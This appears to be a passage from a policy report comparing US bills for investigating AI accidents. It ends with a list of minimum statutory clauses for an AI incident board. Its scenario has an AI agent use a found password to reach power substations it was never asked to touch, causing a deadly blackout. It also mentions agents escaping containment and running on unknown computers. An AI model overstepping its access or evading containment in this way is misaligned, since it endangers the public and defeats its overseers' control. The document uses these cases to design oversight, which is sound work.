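The table assumes that every proposal is in force. It includes the energy regulators, who already investigate large blackouts.

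| Body | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 365 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy regulators | Start examining the grid | Know roughly how the outage spread | Can report on the grid, but have little expertise in the model |
| Markey's board | Can subpoena all three companies | Has most of the records, unless a company resists in court | Can publish causes and recommendations |
| ROOT CAUSE board | Can vote to investigate | Studies the evidence, perhaps only what the companies volunteer | Can recommend changes |
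| Warner's board and NIST | Have no investigative role | NIST can accept voluntary reports | NIST can list the incident and its causal factors |
| Homeland Security, under the Kill Switch Act | Can order the developer to suspend the model | Should have the developer's report | Can still order corrections, but has no clear duty to explain the accident |
| Government, under the FRONTIER Act | Waits for the developer's report | Should have the report | Can see what the developer's auditors found |
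| Agency under the 2025 incident regime | Coordinates containment | Tests the model and demands documents | Can require repairs |

The most urgent task on day 1 is to stop the cloud company from erasing the machine. A subpoena might arrive too late, and shutting the agent down under an emergency order could destroy the transcript. An order under the Kill Switch Act should therefore require the companies to copy the machine before switching it off, unless the delay would endanger someone.

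After forty deaths, the companies would expect lawsuits and so would have to keep their evidence. But the cloud company might not learn for days that its machine was involved. Whoever leads the investigation needs to notify all three companies within hours, including those that have done nothing wrong.

By day 30 the companies would probably be blaming one another. The developer could point out that the electricity company had left a password where the agent could find it. The electricity company could reply that it had never asked the agent to touch the substations. Both statements may be true, and an investigator who could see only one company's records would probably find the cause at one of the others.

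If the electricity company had given the agent the password, the blackout might not count as a hack or a cyber incident. Markey's board and the ROOT CAUSE board could then both lack jurisdiction over the forty deaths.

### Objections and replies

The blackout could bring in energy regulators, a safety board, prosecutors, state attorneys general and several committees of Congress. The bills would add to this duplication. Moran has also proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A developer could then owe Commerce and Homeland Security separate reports on the same event, with different deadlines. It would be sensible for the agencies to share a single report and have one lead investigator, as Arnold and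 Llerena suggest. Prosecutors and regulators would still do their own work, but from copies of the same evidence.

Secrecy is a harder problem. An investigator's files could help a spy steal a model, and an accident might involve a military system. Warner's bill requires its board's members to hold Top Secret clearances and lets the Commerce Secretary close meetings. The Secretary could also close a meeting to protect "proprietary business information", a category broad enough to hide much that is merely embarrassing. An investigating board could put secret material in a separate annex and publish everything else. It would also need a written rule for military accidents, perhaps leaving them to a cleared team that reports to Congress.

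Nobody disputes that experts are scarce. The BRIDGE AI Act, which House Republicans introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a pilot programme to bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into CISA. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

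An investigating board could borrow people from that office, but not to lead an inquiry into a model they had tested and found acceptable. The National Security Agency would have the same conflict of interest, because Warner's bill would give it access to each frontier model at least 21 days before release.

AI has caused few disasters, but a board could also learn from near misses, which have been more common. LawAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. Lessons about one model may not apply to the next, which could be trained differently, but lessons about ignored alerts and open network connections should last longer.

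Rules about AI go out of date quickly. The Kill Switch Act would generally apply to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop, and a model with the same abilities may cost much less in a few years. Moran's reporting bill would have the Commerce Department designate models by capability, and officials could revise those designations. This problem affects a safety board less because it writes no technical rules. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI argue that governments should avoid overregulation now but quickly build the institutions and legal powers they may need later, because this takes years.

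An ordinary inquiry would be impossible after some catastrophes. The AI agent involved might still be running on computers nobody has found, or the power might be off for months. Emergency response would have to take priority, and investigators could do little more than save records and pass on anything that might help stop the agent. A board can prepare by keeping copies of vital evidence in several places, arranging for an allied country's board to take over, and using analysis tools that do not depend on the model under investigation.

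These preparations would be useless after a disaster that destroyed the government or killed most of the people who understood the technology. An investigation can help with a disaster on that scale only if it takes place beforehand, which is a good reason to investigate near misses thoroughly.

### The minimum clauses

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report some incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. A federal law could create a board and still leave both unspecified.

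The Medicare breach shows why the details matter. Based on the dates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), OpenAI discovered the breach more than three weeks after any logs it kept for only 30 days would have been deleted.

A workable American statute would need at least the following clauses.

| Clause | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| The board may investigate any serious AI failure, including one inside a company or a test | A law about hacking could miss a blackout caused by an agent with a valid password |
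| It must investigate above a set level of harm, may investigate near misses, and must publish its reasons for declining a serious one | Officials could otherwise avoid an awkward case, as they did with SolarWinds |
| Developers and companies that run agents must report a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and add details later | The board cannot investigate an event it has not heard about |
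| Companies must keep the logs of agents that can act on outside systems for at least six months, and stop all relevant deletion after a credible report | Some incidents take months to discover |
| The board can compel evidence from developers, operators, cloud companies and other suppliers, and can have the model rerun | No single company may hold enough to explain the failure |
| The board belongs to no other agency, sends its budget request directly to Congress, and must publish its staff's factual findings | The president can probably dismiss the members, so other safeguards have to protect the work |
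| Congress authorises money for a permanent technical team | The Chemical Safety Board had legal powers for seven years before it had the money to use them |
| The board controls tests that could alter evidence, and other agencies receive copies | Several inquiries may need the same evidence |
| Interviews receive legal protection, and the board's conclusions stay out of damages suits, but existing company records do not become secret | Employees need to speak freely, and victims still need evidence |
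| The board publishes a factual report within a year and decides what to withhold after hearing the company's objections | A company should not edit the account of its own accident |
| Recipients answer recommendations publicly within 90 days, and a separate authority can suspend a dangerous model | A recommendation cannot stop a model that may cause another accident tomorrow |
| The board can preserve and share evidence for a foreign investigation, with limits for national security | The victims may be in a country that cannot compel the developer |
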